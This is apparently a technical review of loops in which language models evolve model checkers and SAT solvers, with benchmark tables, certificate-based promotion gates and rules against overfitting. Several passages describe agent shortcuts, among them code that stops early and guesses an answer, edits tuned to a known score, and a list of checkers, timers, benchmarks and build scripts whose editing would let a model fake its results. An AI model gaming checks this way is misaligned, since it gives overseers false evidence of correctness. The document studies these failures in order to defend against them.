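The prompt instructs the evaluator to treat the recorded pass or fail of each run as the truth, and to accept only if every run passed. A language model will nearly always follow such an instruction, but a gate should be more reliable than that. The evaluator also sees only shortened logs and measurements, cut to fit the model's context window, while the checks themselves run on the complete files. If the framework reads the check results before promoting an edit, the evaluator can only make the gate stricter. But if the evaluator's ACCEPT is final, a misread result could let a failed edit through. A few lines of code that check the recorded results before promotion would rule this out, and they are worth adding to any copy of the design.

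### Results

The 100 circuits that guided the evolution came from the Hardware Model Checking Competition and ranged from trivial ones to some whose checks might never finish. Miao and colleagues tested the final program on another 100 competition circuits, not used in the evolution, and on 302 verification problems from industry. The time limit was again 1,800 seconds. Each cell below gives the number of circuits solved, then PAR2 in seconds.

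| Program | Evolution set (100) | Unseen set (100) | Industrial set (302) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC3ref | 75; 1,050.61 | 75; 1,068.33 | 187; 1,403.31 |
| IC3ref with CaDiCaL | 85; 718.87 | 85; 732.28 | 198; 1,302.13 |
| ABC | 86; 665.59 | 88; 618.59 | 185; 1,417.50 |
| rIC3 with CaDiCaL | 86; 639.61 | 89; 524.35 | 182; 1,449.78 |
| IC3-Evolve | 92; 490.67 | 94; 464.56 | 225; 1,044.26 |

IC3-Evolve comes first on all three sets, but some of its advantage over IC3ref comes from replacing MiniSat with CaDiCaL, a newer SAT solver, rather than from the language model's edits. The second row gives the results for IC3ref with only that replacement, so subtracting them from IC3-Evolve's results gives an estimate of what the edits contributed.

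| Set | Total fall in PAR2 | From the new SAT solver | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | 559.94 | 331.74 (59%) | 228.20 (41%) |
| Unseen | 603.77 | 336.05 (56%) | 267.72 (44%) |
| Industrial | 359.05 | 101.18 (28%) | 257.87 (72%) |

The remaining improvement is still considerable, and it is as large on the unseen circuits as on those that guided the search. This is good evidence that the edits did not merely suit the evolution set. With the edits, the program solved 7, 9 and 27 more circuits on the three sets than it did with CaDiCaL alone. This estimate of the edits' effect is rough, because an edit may work better with one SAT solver than with another, and Miao and colleagues don't report results for the evolved program on MiniSat.

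The comparison with rIC3 doesn't show that the evolved program would beat rIC3 as its developers enter it in the competition. rIC3 won the bit-level safety track in 2024 and 2025 with a SAT solver that its developers had optimised for the kind of queries IC3 makes. Miao and colleagues ran it with CaDiCaL instead so that all the differences would lie in the IC3 code, which is a sensible way to measure the edits. Oddly, both rIC3 and ABC solved fewer of the industrial circuits than the plain 2013 reference program did. ABC dominated the same track for years, and could not take part in 2024 only because it produces no certificates. Their strengths in competition evidently did not help much with the industrial circuits, so a lead over them there is less impressive than their reputation suggests.

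IC3-Evolve's gain on the industrial set came entirely from safety proofs. It proved 189 circuits safe, against 148 for IC3ref, but found only 36 counterexamples, against 39 for IC3ref and 38 for IC3ref with CaDiCaL. So for at least three faulty designs, IC3ref produced a trace within half an hour and the evolved program did not. That is a step backwards for someone who mainly wants to find bugs in a chip, but it may not matter much in practice. An engineer can also run bounded model checking, which searches for violations within a fixed number of steps and, as Bradley notes, is often faster than IC3 at finding bugs. On the unseen competition circuits, the evolved program found 28 counterexamples, two more than IC3ref and the same number as IC3ref with CaDiCaL.

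### Where the PAR2 gain comes from

PAR2 mixes two quantities, the number of timeouts and the time that the solved circuits take. With 100 circuits and a limit of 1,800 seconds, each timeout adds 36 seconds to the average. On the evolution set the score splits as follows:

| Program | Timeouts | Seconds from timeouts | Seconds from solved circuits | PAR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC3ref | 25 | 900 | 150.61 | 1,050.61 |
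| IC3ref with CaDiCaL | 15 | 540 | 178.87 | 718.87 |
| IC3-Evolve | 8 | 288 | 202.67 | 490.67 |

More than half of the evolved program's score still comes from eight circuits that it cannot solve. The whole improvement comes from fewer timeouts, since the total time on solved circuits went up. The average time per solved circuit is about 201 seconds for IC3ref and 220 for IC3-Evolve, but the extra circuits that IC3-Evolve solves are presumably harder and would raise its average even if it ran faster on all the others. The published totals do not show that an engineer whose circuits already finish would save any time. They also depend on the time limit, and the ranking could be different with several hours per circuit.

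### The accepted edits to push propagation

Miao and colleagues describe in detail one stretch of the search where the loop could edit only push propagation. The loop accepted three changes over 13 rounds.

| Round | Change | PAR2 | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1,050.61 | 25 |
| 2 | Tidy up the stored lemmas only after a successful push, or at regular intervals | 1,050.42 | 25 |
| 4 | Skip frames where pushing has failed repeatedly | 983.73 | 22 |
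| 13 | Give each frame a budget of attempts that depends on its recent success | 943.07 | 21 |

Each change builds on the one before. The edit in round 2 improved the score by only 0.19 seconds in 1,050, but it also made the program record how often pushes succeed, and the later edits use that kind of information to decide where to focus effort. A human expert might well have worked the same way. Still, the round 2 improvement is far too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in running time, so the edit was promoted partly by luck.

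In round 4, three more circuits finished within the 30-minute limit. If the other timings hardly changed, those three took about 23 minutes each, so a modest time saving on a few borderline circuits may account for the largest drop in this stretch.

These edits are also about as safe as an edit to a verification tool can be, because each makes the program skip or postpone optional work. A lemma that IC3 fails to push stays in an earlier frame, where it is still true, so at worst the search takes longer.

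### What happens with only one slot open

Miao and colleagues tested whether the different slots matter by repeating the evolution four times, each time with a single slot open for the whole budget. They also combined the best edits from the four runs without further search.

| Version | Evolution set: solved; PAR2 | Unseen set: solved; PAR2 |
|---|---|---|
| IC3ref | 75; 1,050.61 | 75; 1,068.33 |
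| Proof obligations only | 78; 995.35 | 75; 1,093.42 |
| Predecessor generalisation only | 79; 954.36 | 78; 970.38 |
| Inductive generalisation only | 78; 927.80 | 84; 803.73 |
| Push propagation only | 76; 1,016.05 | 75; 1,139.22 |
| Best edits combined | 78; 944.86 | 85; 775.19 |
| IC3-Evolve | 92; 490.67 | 94; 464.56 |

IC3-Evolve concludes that IC3's heuristics depend on one another, so that only a search across all the slots finds large gains. The results don't fully establish this, because the versions compared probably use different SAT solvers. The first row is IC3ref with MiniSat, so the single-slot versions probably use MiniSat too, while the last row uses CaDiCaL. IC3ref with CaDiCaL and no edits scored 718.87 and 732.28, better than every partial version in the table. If CaDiCaL saved the combined edits as many seconds as it saved IC3ref, they would score about 613 on the evolution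 set and 439 on the unseen set, and the second score would beat IC3-Evolve's. Savings rarely add up exactly, but a fair test would use the same SAT solver for every version.

The row for push propagation is also puzzling. That version reached 1,016.05 seconds with the full budget, but in the stretch described above, the same slot, starting program and circuits had given 943.07 seconds after 13 rounds. The champion's score should never get worse during a run, so the two runs must have taken different paths. Miao and colleagues do not explain the 73-second gap, which is nearly as large as the 88 seconds between the best and worst of the four single-slot versions on the evolution set. One run of each version is therefore too few to tell which slot matters most.

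Two of the single-slot versions did better than IC3ref on the evolution set but worse on the unseen set. An edit can therefore pass the gate and improve the benchmark but still make the program slower on other circuits. The full version did not have this problem, at least on the sets Miao and colleagues tried.

### The edit that would have added nine solved circuits

In rounds 93 and 94 the programmer proposed a new way of cleaning up clauses, the form in which IC3 stores its lemmas. The patched program solved nine more circuits of the evolution set than the champion, whereas all the accepted edits together added seven on top of CaDiCaL. The framework rejected the edit because the evidence failed the independent check. A loop that selected edits only for speed would have promoted it.

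Miao and colleagues don't report what the edit deleted, which check failed or on how many circuits, but a mistake of this sort could look like progress. Implementations of IC3 commonly store each lemma only in the last frame it has reached. A frame with no lemmas of its own is then identical to the next one, which is the signal to stop and answer SAFE. Code that deletes too many lemmas can empty a frame by accident, and the program then stops early and answers SAFE. Any edit that makes a model checker stop early in this way will raise its score, so a search for speed tends to find such edits.

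The nine extra answers may still have been right, with only the evidence wrong. On the toy counter, a program might correctly answer SAFE but give "x is not 5" as its evidence, which CERTIFAIGER would reject. Model checkers written by people also give wrong answers and invalid evidence. Froleyks and colleagues report that 44 of the 1,536 certificates in the 2024 competition were invalid. Eight of these were traces supposedly showing a fault in circuits that other model checkers had proved safe. Every entry initially produced invalid certificates when the organisers tested it on randomly generated circuits before the competition.

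If the fault was only in the certificates, IC3-Evolve may have lost its largest single improvement by rejecting the edit. The evaluator's diagnosis of a rejected edit goes back to the programmer, which can try to repair the edit, but Miao and colleagues mention no corrected version.

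## Limiting the edits and setting the promotion rule

IC3-Evolve prompts for one small patch at a time. SATLUTION, which a team at NVIDIA published seven months earlier, puts almost no limit on the size of an edit. Its language models edit whole SAT solvers, with hundreds of files and tens of thousands of lines. Both loops rely on run certificate checks, which test only a program's answers and so work equally well for patches of any size. But larger edits make it harder for people to trace a gain or a fault to its cause, and they let a model change more of the surrounding system.

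### Editing a whole SAT solver

In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) started SATLUTION from five strong solvers in the 2024 SAT Competition. In each cycle, one Claude model plans a change and another writes it, borrowing from any of the five. The result must remain a single-threaded C or C++ program without external libraries, and it may not treat particular formulas specially.

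A new version then goes through two stages of checking. In the first, it must compile and run on 115 very easy formulas without crashing or giving an obviously wrong answer. In the second, it runs on a larger set of formulas from past competitions, all with known answers. If it reports that a formula has a solution, a checker substitutes the reported values into the formula. If it reports that there is none, it must supply a DRAT proof, which a separate program checks. One wrong answer or invalid proof fails the version. In early experiments, Yu and colleagues checked answers only at the end of the full benchmark, so even a simple programming mistake wasted at least an hour and a half.

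DRAT is a standard proof format for SAT solvers. A DRAT proof is a list of clauses (the brackets of a formula) that the solver adds or deletes, and it ends with the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. To check an added clause, the checker usually assumes that the clause is false and follows the forced consequences. If they contradict each other, the clause follows from the ones already there. The five-bracket formula from the first section has a proof of two lines:

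not y

(the empty clause)

Each line represents one of the two contradictions in the argument given there. The checker finds the first by assuming y is true. It finds the second without an assumption, by following the consequences of "not y".

DRAT stands for "deletion resolution asymmetric tautology". Deleting clauses keeps the checker's list short, and it is safe because removing a clause cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. The format also permits adding some clauses that do not follow from the formula, as long as the checker can confirm that they never remove the last solution. Solvers need such clauses to justify some of their simplifications.

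If a version passes, the team runs it on all 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. The team's 800-node cluster can run two versions on every formula at once, so an evaluation takes at most about 83 minutes. The project used roughly 90,000 CPU-hours and cost less than $20,000, including $1,938 for the language models.

Over 70 cycles, the checks removed 24 versions. Eleven crashed on some of the 400 formulas, four failed validation, and nine were significantly slower. The eleven that crashed had presumably passed the 115 easy formulas, which quickly expose gross mistakes but little else. No version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas.

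The loop never used the formulas from the 2025 competition, so they make a fair test. On the team's own machines, the best evolved solver solved 347 of them, against 334 for the 2025 winner and 331 for the runner-up. The official counts for those two, 327 and 321, came from different hardware and are not comparable with the 347. The next two evolved solvers solved 345 and 344, so the lead does not depend on one lucky version.

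It is much harder to say where the lead came from, because the solver code grew by more than 10,000 lines and its parts depend on one another so heavily that Yu and colleagues found it difficult to test any of them separately. IC3-Evolve's history, by contrast, includes a score for every accepted patch. People were also more involved than the word "autonomous" in the paper's title suggests. The agents often struggled when running fully automatically, and researchers stepped in to deal with wrong answers and memory errors, and later to suggest what to try next.

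Before the loop started, the researchers also wrote rules for the agents on how solvers work, what counts as correct and which shortcuts to avoid. In a preliminary run of 20 cycles without these rules, seven cycles failed and eight produced much worse solvers. Some of the code stopped early and guessed that a formula had a solution. The main run, with the rules, did far better, with 24 rejected versions in 70 cycles, although the two runs may have differed in other ways.

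After each cycle, the agents add their own rules, along with scripts that scan the code for forbidden patterns. One example script checks for early guessing by searching for three names, including "predictive_sat", so it would miss code that did the same thing under another name. This gap matters little as long as the rules only guide the search and the hand-written verifier determines what is correct.

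Yu and colleagues withheld the PAR2 score from the agents for the first 33 cycles because they wanted better solvers in general and expected that an agent aiming at a known competition score would find odd optimisations for it. The agents' behaviour suggests that the choice of feedback matters. While the number of solved formulas was their main feedback, they mostly worked on formulas without solutions. Once they saw PAR2 and finer timings, they turned to medium-hard formulas with solutions, where a gain lowers PAR2 most. Withholding the score cannot remove every such incentive, though. The number of solved formulas also depends on the 5,000-second time limit, so an agent can raise it by concentrating on formulas that would take slightly longer than that.

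In *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, Yu and Ren (2026) took a middle course on limiting edits to ABC, one of the tools compared with IC3-Evolve. Their version of ABC has 1.2 million lines of code, and each of three coding agents may edit only its own directory. After a build, an equivalence checker compares test circuits before and after ABC transforms them. If there is a single mismatch, the whole iteration is rejected before its quality is measured. The checker is itself part of ABC, so it should run from an untouched copy. Otherwise, one edit could break both the tool and the check.

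### What the model must not be able to change

The checker is only one of the things that need protection.

| Protected item | What could happen if the model could edit it |
|---|---|
| Checker and its settings | It accepts invalid evidence, or never runs |
| Specification, including the test circuits or formulas | The evidence is valid, but for an easier problem |
| Benchmark answers and held-out tests | The program stores the answers instead of computing them |
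| Build and run scripts | The gate tests one program and promotes another |
| Timer, time limit and score calculation | The program looks faster without being faster |
| Stored champion and past results | The team has nothing reliable to return to |

SATLUTION's verifier and evaluator are outside the agents' task, but the agents edit Makefiles and other build scripts. This is convenient because new source files need build instructions. However, a build script can do anything the account running it can do, such as fetching a different solver or overwriting files outside the project. It would be safer if the agents supplied only source files and a list of them, and a protected script built the program in a clean environment.

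The gate should also record exactly what it tested. *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting* (Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh, 2026) describes a system that translates physics simulation code to run on graphics processors. The system stores each result with a hash of the source code, a short fingerprint that changes if the code does. A language model chooses and orders the checking tools, but a fixed policy makes certain checks mandatory, and a translation cannot be accepted if any of those checks fails or is left unresolved.

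*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the separation especially clearly. Its agent proves theorems in Lean and, between generations, rewrites its own code, prompts and tools, which are in a mutable workspace. A trusted runtime that the agent cannot change contains the Lean verification, scoring and benchmark management.

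Rewritten code must run and return output in the right format before it can be evaluated. To decide whether the agent has solved a problem, the runtime ignores the agent's report, joins the returned proof to the original theorem statement, and checks the result in its own copy of Lean. It rejects commands that would let the agent substitute another theorem, as well as the keywords "sorry" and "admit", which make Lean accept a proof with gaps. The agent's code runs in a separate process on a copy of the workspace. If the runtime detects a change to a protected file, it reverts or rejects the change and records it.

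These restrictions block some useful edits. One version of the agent included a lemma-lookup tool that had to start other programs, which the runtime forbids, and its successor scored poorly without the tool. Even so, the share of problems solved in a held-out set of 244 rose from 12.7% to 45.1% in 15 generations. Li and colleagues ran the experiment only once, so another run might give a rather different figure.

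### Correctness as a condition

The promotion rule should use the protected checker's verdict as a filter, not as part of a single score. Even with a large penalty for each wrong answer, a single score lets a challenger make up for wrong answers elsewhere. Suppose the champion runs out of time on 25 of 100 circuits. The challenger immediately answers SAFE on all 25, and 20 of those answers are correct. If a wrong answer counts as three timeouts, the challenger's five wrong answers count as 15 timeouts, compared with the champion's 25, so the challenger gets the better score.

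If a wrong answer is penalized as much as k timeouts, guessing improves the score whenever fewer than one guess in k is wrong. A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem on a benchmark where nearly all the hard circuits are safe, because guessing "safe" is almost always right. The solvers that guessed early in SATLUTION's 20-cycle run took this kind of shortcut.

The promotion rule should check the evidence first and compare scores only afterwards, as IC3-Evolve does. A team may accept slightly higher memory use in exchange for a faster program, but it should reject any edit that produces a false proof, however much faster the program becomes.

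### Regression budgets and TAME

Performance trade-offs are acceptable, but an average can hide large ones. The winner of the 2025 SAT Competition had the best overall PAR2 but was slightly worse than the runner-up on formulas without solutions. Someone who mainly needs proofs that no solution exists might prefer the runner-up. A regression budget limits such losses. A team could require that a challenger lower the overall PAR2 and solve at most two fewer formulas than the current solver in any family.

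Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, give a precise rule of this kind. They developed it for loops that rewrite prompts, but it works for anything with a score between 0 and 1 in each of several categories, such as the share of formulas solved in each family. The challenger replaces the champion only if both of these are true:

(challenger's average) − (champion's average) ≥ τ

for every category c: (challenger's score in c) ≥ a(c) − η

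The margin τ is the smallest improvement that counts. The tolerance η is the amount of regression the rule allows, and the anchor a(c) is the baseline score for measuring losses in category c. The anchor can be the current champion's score, the starting program's score, or the best score any champion has reached so far.

The choice of anchor matters a great deal. One of Hamm and Zhang's examples has two categories, A and B, with starting scores of 0.50 and 0.10. The margin is 0.005, the tolerance is 0.02, and the measurements are exact. Six edits first raise A to 0.80 and leave B unchanged. The loop then proposes up to 25 more edits, each of which lowers A by 0.019 and raises B by 0.035, for an average gain of 0.008.

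| Anchor | Accepted of the last 25 | Final A | Final B | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current champion | 25 | 0.325 | 0.975 | 0.650 |
| Start of the run | 16 | 0.496 | 0.660 | 0.578 |
| Best so far | 1 | 0.781 | 0.135 | 0.458 |

Each edit is within the tolerance when compared with the current champion, but together the edits lower A from 0.80 to 0.325. A regression test that compares each new version only with the last one can miss this kind of cumulative decline. The two fixed anchors prevent the decline, but they also prevent much of the gain in B. Which result is best depends on whether users of A can do without it, so someone has to decide this before the loop starts.

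With the start anchor, no category's true score ever falls more than η + 2ε below its starting value, however many edits the loop accepts, where ε is the largest error in any measured score. With the best-so-far anchor, the same limit applies to falls below any earlier champion. The factor of 2 is necessary because the two scores being compared can have errors in opposite directions. Suppose that η is 0.02, ε is 0.05, and the starting program's true score of 0.80 is measured as 0.75. A challenger with a true score of 0.68 is measured as 0.73. The rule accepts it because the measured loss is only 0.02, although the true loss is 0.12.

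Checking only the final program may not reveal these losses. Hamm and Zhang ran 30 prompt-editing loops without any check on categories. In 13 of them, at least one version that the loop had put into use scored more than 0.2 below the starting score in some category, but none of the 30 final versions showed such a loss. It never happened in 30 runs with the start and best-so-far anchors. The average score rose less with these anchors, by 0.37 and 0.34, than the 0.44 for a loop that kept anything better. The model was small and the runs short, and the rule protects only measured categories.

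### Rollback

Some regressions appear only after promotion, when the program runs on new inputs or a longer benchmark. The loop should therefore keep every past champion, along with the compiler version and build settings needed to rebuild it. SATLUTION stores each version in its own directory, with notes on its expected and measured effects.

*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds rollback into the search. Its loop edits the prompts, tools and memory of coding agents, and each edit comes with a prediction of which tasks will improve and which will get worse. The next round tests the prediction, and the loop reverts edits that prove harmful.

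Going back to the previous champion is easy, but removing one edit from the middle of the history is harder. Later edits may depend on it, and the remaining program is a new combination that has never been through the gate, so it has to pass as a challenger like any other. Removing an edit is simpler with small patches than with SATLUTION's large ones, where a single version may contain several unrelated changes.

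### Avoiding promotion by luck

Running times vary between runs, and any benchmark is only a sample of the problems people will want to solve. If a loop picks the best-scoring of several equally good challengers, that challenger will therefore look better than it is. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the size of this effect for normally distributed errors. The best-scoring of four equal candidates appears about 1.03 standard deviations above its true value, and the best-scoring of sixteen about 1.77. If repeated PAR2 measurements varied with a standard deviation of five seconds, the best-scoring of sixteen equally fast challengers would seem about nine seconds faster than the others on average. By comparison, IC3-Evolve promoted one edit for an improvement of 0.19 seconds.

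In Hu and Tang's experiments, language models rewrote their own instructions, and the loop kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on questions the loop had never used. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of the proposed rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting, which left many bad candidates that could win by chance.

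The margin τ in TAME is meant to prevent this. If τ is larger than the possible error in the measured gain, every promotion raises the true average. But the bound on this error is very cautious. For 400 fresh formulas at each of 70 decisions and a 5% risk of any mistake, it gives a margin of about 0.20. An edit would have to solve about 80 more formulas than the champion, while SATLUTION's best solver finished 13 ahead of the 2025 winner. In Hamm and Zhang's simulations with 100 test items in each of six categories, the guaranteed margin let through one edit in 18,000 runs.

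A smaller margin has no such guarantee but is much more practical. In a test that started from a good prompt, the loop with no margin accepted 120 edits, 54 of which brought no real gain. With a margin of one standard error, it accepted 39 edits, nine of which brought no gain, and the total improvement was nearly the same. Anyone who builds a loop like IC3-Evolve could run the champion several times, measure how much its PAR2 varies, and set the margin accordingly.

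Reusing a benchmark over many rounds creates another problem, because the model learns from earlier results and adapts its edits to those tests. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) address this with a method called REUSE in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*. The model may study separate development data without limit, but from the promotion tests it learns only which challenger won, if any. REUSE also requires stronger evidence for promotion as the run goes on, because the number of possible histories grows.

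For example, suppose each round has one challenger and the risk of any false promotion in the whole run is limited to 5%. Half of that risk goes to the promotion test and the other half to an estimate of the total improvement. In the first round, a challenger qualifies for promotion if it solves eight formulas that the champion cannot and still solves every formula that the champion can. In round 50, after three promotions, it must solve 36 formulas that the champion cannot, again without losing any.

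Sun and colleagues tried this on a loop that improves a program for classifying types of forest. Over 30 runs of 200 rounds, with 2,000 promotion tests, a loop that always kept the best-looking candidate made 75 false promotions, almost a fifth of all its promotions, while REUSE made none. The final programs were still almost equally good, improving by 7.04 and 7.02 percentage points. Hu and Tang also found that the stricter rules they tried produced no better final results than keeping whatever scored higher.

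A strict promotion rule may not produce a faster program, but it is still worth having for software because every useless edit adds code to maintain and may cause faults on untested inputs. The rule also makes the reported gains more believable.

Neither SATLUTION nor IC3-Evolve meets the conditions for the REUSE guarantee, since both give the model detailed results from the same benchmark that decides promotion. A team building a new loop could divide its problems into three sets. The model would see everything about the first, only the promotion decision for the second, and nothing about the third. The team would use the third set once, at the end, to compare the original program with the final one. If the second set is too small for the formal guarantee, hiding its detailed results still removes one source of overfitting.

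None of this weakens the evidence for individual answers. A valid DRAT proof shows that its formula has no solution, no matter how often the loop has used that formula.

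## What certificates from test runs leave unproved

*Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) points out that a checked proof can be trusted even if the solver that produced it has flaws. A flawed solver can therefore produce many proofs that pass the check.

IC3-Evolve's gate establishes only that the promoted program answered correctly on the circuits it solved during the search, 92 of them for the final version. Miao and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the gate prevents unsound edits from reaching deployment. If a sound edit is one after which the program never gives a wrong answer on any circuit, no number of test runs can establish that an edit is sound.

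Their argument that heuristics cannot cause wrong answers while IC3's own checks stay in place probably holds for the push-propagation edits. But no tool verified this, and the search also edited other parts of the program. Yu and colleagues report that no version of their SAT solver that passed both stages misclassified a competition formula. This evidence does not support the "strict correctness guarantees" they write of elsewhere.

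Checking a run's certificate is a very reliable way to judge that run's answer, but it is still a form of testing and covers only the inputs that someone ran. In an ordinary test, someone has to know the right answer in advance, and a program that guesses between yes and no will often be right. With certificates, the gate can detect lucky guesses and use problems that nobody has solved before.

### How much 92 correct answers show

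Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an edit makes the program answer wrongly on 1% of the circuits its users will give it. Suppose too that the 92 solved circuits are independent random draws from the same source. The chance that all 92 answers are correct is

0.99^92 ≈ 0.40

so the gate would accept such an edit about 40% of the time. The calculation also works in reverse. The highest error rate p that is compatible with 92 clean runs, at 95% confidence, satisfies

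(1 − p)^92 = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3.2%. If the true rate were higher than that, 92 clean runs would happen less than 5% of the time.

This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so it falls slowly. Lowering it to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs, and one in a million takes about 3 million. The evolved program averaged 220 seconds on the circuits it solved, and at that rate 3 million runs would take one processor 21 years. The limit is also higher for each kind of answer separately, which matters because traces and invariants come from different code. The 92 answers were 24 traces and 68 invariants, which give limits of about 12% for UNSAFE answers and 4.3% for SAFE ones.

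Even these figures are too optimistic, because the runs were not independent draws. Miao and colleagues chose the circuits to cover a range of difficulty, and competition circuits often come in families of similar designs. The loop also used the same circuits for 200 rounds, which gave faulty edits many chances to pass. The next table shows this effect, assuming 200 different edits with the same error rate and unrelated faults.

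| Error rate of each edit | Chance that one edit passes 92 runs | Chance that at least one of 200 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| 3.2% | 5% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 0.9% | 83% |
| 10% | 0.006% | 1.2% |

A single edit that is wrong on 5% of circuits would almost certainly fail on at least one of the gate's 100 test circuits, but if 200 such edits were tried, at least one would probably pass. Most of IC3-Evolve's edits may have been sound, leaving little for the gate to catch. Feedback makes the problem worse, however, because the programmer model can keep repairing a rejected edit until it works on the 100 test circuits, which removes the faults those circuits trigger and leaves any others in place.

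Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, describe a fault whose discovery depended on the choice of test inputs. They had a coding agent write separate SAT solvers for 189 families of formulas. The solver for one family, about routing connections on programmable chips, read its input in blocks of 64 kilobytes. If a minus sign fell exactly at the end of a block, the solver lost it and read "not x" as "x". The researchers found the fault only when they ran each solver on the other families and a proof checker rejected one of the results. Further tests on the original family might never have exposed it.

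Circuits that time out provide no evidence that the program is correct. The evolved program left eight of the 100 circuits unsolved, and 77 of the 302 industrial ones. Users are most likely to raise the time limit for these circuits, perhaps to a whole day. The program may then produce answers after many hours of search, in a state that no 30-minute test reached. For example, a program with a counter that overflows after ten hours would pass every round of the gate.

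### Did the held-out answers have certificates?

Both teams also tested their final programs on problems that the loop had not used. Miao and colleagues report the number of circuits solved and the PAR2 scores, but do not say whether AIGSIM and CERTIFAIGER checked these answers. Yu and colleagues do not mention proof checks for the 2025 competition formulas either. Both teams had the tools for these checks and may well have run them.

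Certificates for the evolved program's SAFE answers would be especially useful on problems that other programs did not solve. On the industrial set, the evolved program reported 189 circuits safe, against 160 for IC3ref with CaDiCaL, so at least 29 of its SAFE answers have no matching answer from the unedited program. A wrong SAFE answer could hide a fault in a chip, and a certificate would rule that out. Certificates for all 319 answers on the two held-out sets would also be better evidence about the program than the original 92, because there would be more of them and the circuits played no part in selecting the edits. They would lower the illustrative limit to about 0.9%.

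### Checking every answer in use

The remedy is to deploy the checker along with the program. For each input x, the combined system works as follows:

1. Run P′ on x with a time limit.
2. If P′ returns an answer y and a certificate w, run the checker C on (x, y, w).
3. If C accepts, return y. Otherwise, return "unknown".

If C is sound, this system never returns a wrong answer. The guarantee requires nothing of P′, so it doesn't matter how many edits a model tried or which benchmark was used to select them. If an edit gave wrong answers on 1% of inputs, the system would return "unknown" on those inputs.

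However, the guarantee doesn't ensure an answer, since a system that always returned "unknown" would satisfy it. It also sets no limit on how long an answer takes. The team can reduce both problems by keeping the old program as a fallback. If the old and new programs run at the same time and the system returns the first certified answer, users rarely wait much longer than before, though they need a second processor. Green and colleagues simulated a similar race between four SAT solvers, which ended when any of them returned a verified answer. Benchmarks are still useful because they measure how often and how quickly answers arrive.

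The checker examines only the answer. A solver could return a correct answer with a valid proof and also delete the user's files, so it should run in an environment where it can't do such damage.

SAT competitions already work much like this. The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* requires solvers in the main track to provide certificates whether or not a formula has a solution, and the same rules apply to AI-generated solvers. A wrong answer or certificate disqualifies a solver, according to the competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) explains that a formula counts as unsolved if the proof checker runs out of time.

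Green and colleagues found that real systems often accept their SAT solver's answers without having it output a proof. They tried their own solvers in five such systems. In two, both for checking circuits, their solvers were faster than the existing setup even when the time for proof checking was included.

### What the checks cost

Proofs can take up a lot of storage. A 2026 competition for pseudo-Boolean solvers, which handle weighted sums of true-or-false values, produced more than 5 terabytes of proofs, according to the French computer science laboratory that ran it (CRIL, 2026). The rules allowed up to 100 gigabytes for a single proof.

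The time needed varies just as widely. Philipp had AI agents add certificate output to clingo, a solver for logic programs, which made solving take about 16% longer. For 3,726 queries that the Verus verifier had sent to its solver, checking the certificates and the last step of Verus's translation took 1,345 seconds. Verus itself had taken 1,405 seconds, so checking nearly doubled the total time, which many users could accept.

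Green and colleagues' specialised solvers had PAR2 scores 12 times better on average than those of the best general solvers, but only 5 times better when checking time was included. On one problem family, including checking time turned a 917-fold advantage into a score more than three times worse (a ratio of 0.278), because the specialised solver quickly produced proofs that took a long time to check. A loop that leaves checking time out of its score would select such a solver, so a team that plans to check answers in use should include checking time in PAR2.

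Better proof formats reduce the work of checking a proof. In the LRAT format, each step of a proof lists the earlier clauses that justify it, so the checker does not have to search for them. Philipp's agents wrote an LRAT checker and proved it correct. On large proofs, it was as fast as the fastest unverified checker, and with eight threads it took 38% of that checker's time.

The check can also run while the solver is working. SAtRes (2026), a research group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, entered a version of its parallel solver Mallob that does this in the 2026 SAT Competition. It performed significantly worse than the group's main entry, but it also used a different underlying solver, so we cannot tell how much of the difference came from checking. SAtRes' *TACAS'26* (2026) extends the method to incremental solving, in which a program asks one running solver a series of related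 questions. Verification tools such as CBMC and Kani use solvers this way, but Green and colleagues' solvers do not yet support it.

A checker can also reject correct answers. When Green and colleagues ran their solvers on unfamiliar formulas, results from seven pairings of solver and formula family failed the check. Six of these failures came from a bug in a tool that fills in missing proof details before the verified checker runs. Such a bug does not cause the checker to accept wrong answers.

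### Programs that struggle to produce certificates

All of this assumes the program can produce valid certificates, and writing the code for that can be harder than writing the solver. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a complete SMT solver, a program that handles formulas combining true-or-false logic with other statements such as equations. Their solver deals with functions assumed only to give equal outputs for equal inputs. For example, it should report that a = b and f(a) ≠ f(b) cannot both be true. It handled 7,468 benchmark problems, compared with 7,500 for the well-established solver z3.

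When a formula had a solution, the model had little trouble printing one that another solver could confirm. For formulas without a solution, Janota and Olšák asked for a proof in Lean. Lean accepted only 285 of 4,169 attempts, about 7%. In 2,244 cases, Lean's automatic proof tool, grind, failed to establish a step. Another 1,314 attempts timed out, and the remaining failures exceeded other limits in Lean. The model had difficulty judging which steps were easy enough for grind and which steps the proof needed. For one class of problems, Janota and Olšák eventually had to write an example proof themselves.

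Janota and Olšák found no erroneous proofs. But if users accepted only certified answers, this solver would be nearly useless for formulas without a solution.

The experiment dates from March 2026, and part of the difficulty came from Lean, which Janota and Olšák admit is not well suited to the task. By November, Philipp's agents, most of them running Claude Opus 5.5, had added certificates to z3 in a format designed for the purpose. All 3,726 Verus queries passed, although most needed only features that the agents had built the format to cover. Queries that involve strings, for example, still come back as "not certified". Newer models and a more suitable format have evidently made certificates much easier to produce, at least when the agents can start from a mature solver.

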